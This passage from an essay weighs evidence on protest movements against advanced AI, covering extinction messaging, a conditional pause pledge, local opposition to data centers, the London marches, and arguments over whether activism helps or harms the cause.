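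Extinction's low ranking matches how people act less well than it did at first. The LessWrong essay contrasts the 300 people at February's march with more than 1,800 signatures on a petition against one data center in a small Pennsylvania town, but the comparison is unfair because signing takes a minute and marching takes an afternoon. In September, tens of thousands of people joined a campaign whose central message is extinction. A paragraph in an experiment may move people less than a warning from a company's own researcher.

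Warnings that AI could cause extinction do not seem to distract people from its other harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich found that people who read apocalyptic warnings about AI stayed just as concerned about its present dangers, as Huber reports for the university. Campaigners could therefore raise both, though raising them is not enough to make people act on either.

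The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends giving concrete examples of harm to communities and explaining how people design and run AI systems. This advice is based on interviews, group discussions and survey experiments with 8,255 Americans between December 2022 and August 2024, according to the institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). The institute wanted people to see AI as a matter of social justice and policy, so its results provide little evidence about messages on extinction.

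These studies all tested messages, and none showed participants an AI protest. Predictions about how the public would react to a march or blockade over AI therefore still depend on experiments about climate, animal rights and other causes.

### A few companies that fear one another

Only a few companies build the most advanced AI systems, so campaigners have few targets, as did those who pressed Britain's four big supermarket chains to drop GM ingredients. But an AI company that pauses alone risks being overtaken, whereas a supermarket risked losing shoppers if it kept GM ingredients after its rivals had dropped them.

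A campaign called Stop the AI Race has designed its demand around this problem. It asks the head of every major AI company to commit publicly to a pause if every other major company in the world credibly does the same. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, calls the demand elegant and writes that he would not have joined a march with the vague message that AI is bad. A company that makes this promise gives up nothing until all the others have made it, but any company can block the pause by refusing. If there were six companies and each had a 70 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all six would agree would be about 12 percent. Early signatures might improve those odds by persuading other companies to sign. But a march in San Francisco puts little pressure on a company in China, and someone would have to check that every company had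 really stopped.

National regulation faces a similar limit. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) covers 43 cases in which people challenged the use or development of AI. One concerned Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that has not paid fines imposed under European data protection law. It has no offices in the EU and no assets there that regulators could seize.

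Campaigns with narrower demands have won more. British students forced the government to withdraw an algorithm that had set their exam grades. Google's employees got the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, though the Pentagon continued it with other contractors. In early 2026 about 15,000 New York nurses went on strike, with AI among the issues, and won contractual safeguards on its use, according to The Contentious Politics of AI Network. The students and nurses could point to a specific harm or threat and to an institution able to fix it.

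Pi and colleagues found that tangible harm with a clear culprit helped challenges succeed. The danger of extinction from AI currently meets neither condition, because the harm has not happened and no single company would be responsible for the race. The study also found that success was often partial or reversible. It can't show how often such challenges fail, because Pi and colleagues selected well-documented, high-impact cases.

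### Data centers as a test

Data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, give residents something specific to oppose. Rogers reports a 2026 Gallup poll in which 71 percent of Americans said they would oppose an AI data center in their area, compared with 53 percent for a nuclear power plant. Republicans, Democrats and independents all opposed the data centers, most often for environmental reasons. Rebbani describes similar objections in India, Chile, Australia and Europe in *Draining water and straining grids*, where the concerns are water, electricity costs, pollution and land.

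Opposition to data centers has had results. According to the LessWrong essay, more than 800 American groups are organizing against them, and local opposition stalled projects worth $156 billion in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Many delayed projects may still go ahead. Seattle adopted a moratorium after residents sent its council more than 96,000 emails, and by July 2026 the New York State Assembly, one of the state's two legislative chambers, had passed a statewide one. *Leaked Memo Shows Republicans Are Terrified of the Backlash* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the issue alarmed Republican strategists in Ohio.

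These campaigns did not depend on large crowds. A march against data centers at Virginia's state capital drew about 200 people, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*, fewer than attended the London march of the same winter. But every data center needs zoning approval, a water permit or the vote of a local official, and opponents can try to block any of these approvals. Antinuclear campaigners in West Germany and the United States had the same advantage. Campaigners lack it when a company trains a more powerful model in an existing data center, because that doesn't require a permit from a town council.

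Whether opposition to data centers helps a movement about extinction risk from AI depends on what the opponents want. The Filipino activist Bello (2026), in *Mobilising against two existential threats*, argues that targeting data centers confronts climate change and AI together. Delays limit the computing power available for training. Bapna, in *Reforming Data Centers and AI for People and Planet*, attributes the backlash both to how companies build data centers and to growing distrust of the AI they power. People who distrust AI might be willing to join a wider movement.

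But companies can satisfy many residents without changing what they do with AI. In early 2026 Anthropic pledged to cover the extra energy costs that its data centers cause, and most of the big technology companies signed a similar pledge. A company can also build in another state or country. Either response resolves a resident's objection to higher electricity bills, but people who fear more powerful models gain at most a delay.

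The London marches show how demands can change as a coalition widens. In February, PauseAI marched with Pull the Plug, a group formed around AI's effects on work, communities and the environment. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) reports that they called for a global pause on frontier research and for binding citizens' assemblies. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), a marcher who feared extinction called the worry about AI's water use "dumb." In November and December, the two groups led separate marches two weeks apart. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* mentions data centers, surveillance and misinformation but not extinction.

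Pull the Plug's wider list of grievances did not obviously bring a bigger crowd. Its march drew hundreds, even with Extinction Rebellion as a co-organizer, and PauseAI's was probably at least as large. Two marches are weak evidence, especially since PauseAI's came after a surge of publicity. Still, a coalition that gains numbers by adding demands may lose unity, and Belgian politicians responded about equally to numbers and unity.

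### Years to build an organization

Mississippi's local movements took more than a decade to achieve some of their effects. If the marchers are right that the danger from AI could arrive within ten years, they may not have that long. Lasting organization would plausibly help them, because people would need to watch how officials carried out any AI law, but no study has tested this for AI.

The September surge shows the difference between interest and organization. Even if only 20,000 people signed up, the November march drew at most 5 percent of that number, though many who signed up probably lived far from London. A speaker at an American march reports in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* that virtually everyone there had a personal connection to someone involved, despite the leafleting. This fits Hahrie Han's view that relationships bring people into lasting activism.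 Some of PauseAI's work resembles what Han calls organizing. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that after a weekend event with speakers from the European Parliament, several participants arranged meetings with their own representatives.

### Would activism help or harm the cause?

People who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about protest. Some worry that it would discredit the cause because the public would associate AI researchers with activists who block roads or throw soup at paintings. In September 2026, a conservative American blog dismissed recent AI protests as "manufactured" panic (Eastman 2026, *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*). Evidence from other causes suggests that the risk depends on the tactic. Disruptive climate protests consistently made activists less popular, while Gethin and Pons found no general backlash against peaceful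 marches. Some activists answer that a more disruptive group would make PauseAI look moderate, but experiments on this "radical flank effect" have had conflicting results.

Another worry is that AI safety will become one party's cause and the other party will turn against it, as happened with climate policy in the United States. Opposition to data centers crosses party lines, and Florida's Republican governor has taken a strong stance against AI. But The Contentious Politics of AI Network reports that the Democrats are increasingly positioning themselves as the party against data centers. Local opposition to data centers could therefore bring the AI movement allies but also tie it to one party.

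Protesters may also win the wrong law. The LessWrong essay, which favors mobilizing the public, cites a recent British AI bill that experts criticized for its loose definitions. It suggests that the public should make the issue impossible to ignore and leave the drafting to specialists. That division of labor is hard to keep once a crowd has marched for a particular demand. A badly designed pause could also speed up progress after it ended, because companies could use the time to stockpile chips or find more efficient ways to train models.

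On the other side, Wilson, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that society changed its response to past dangers when public sentiment forced institutions to act, and that quiet conversations among experts were not enough. But in some countries, opinion on nuclear power seems to have followed government policy. Expert persuasion can also work without a crowd. According to the LessWrong essay, ControlAI, a campaign group, used a team of three to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly.

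The case for public pressure is stronger at the next stage, when companies lobby over the details of a law. The same essay reports that AI companies and their allies held more than 530 ministerial-level meetings in Britain and outnumbered all other voices by 8.7 to 1. It argues that lobbying works best when few people are paying attention, so protest could weaken the companies' advantage by drawing public attention to the issue. The fight over GM labels in the United States suggests that this is unreliable, because companies opposed to labels won all four major state ballots even though most Americans supported labels.

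*You should come to the AI protest* cites research by the political scientist LaGina Gause, who found that legislators respond more to protest by people with few resources, for whom protesting is harder. Legislators may therefore respond more to residents who oppose a data center than to the academics and former AI company employees who have marched in San Francisco. Those marchers have knowledge that residents lack, and they may influence legislators more by sharing it in meetings than by protesting.
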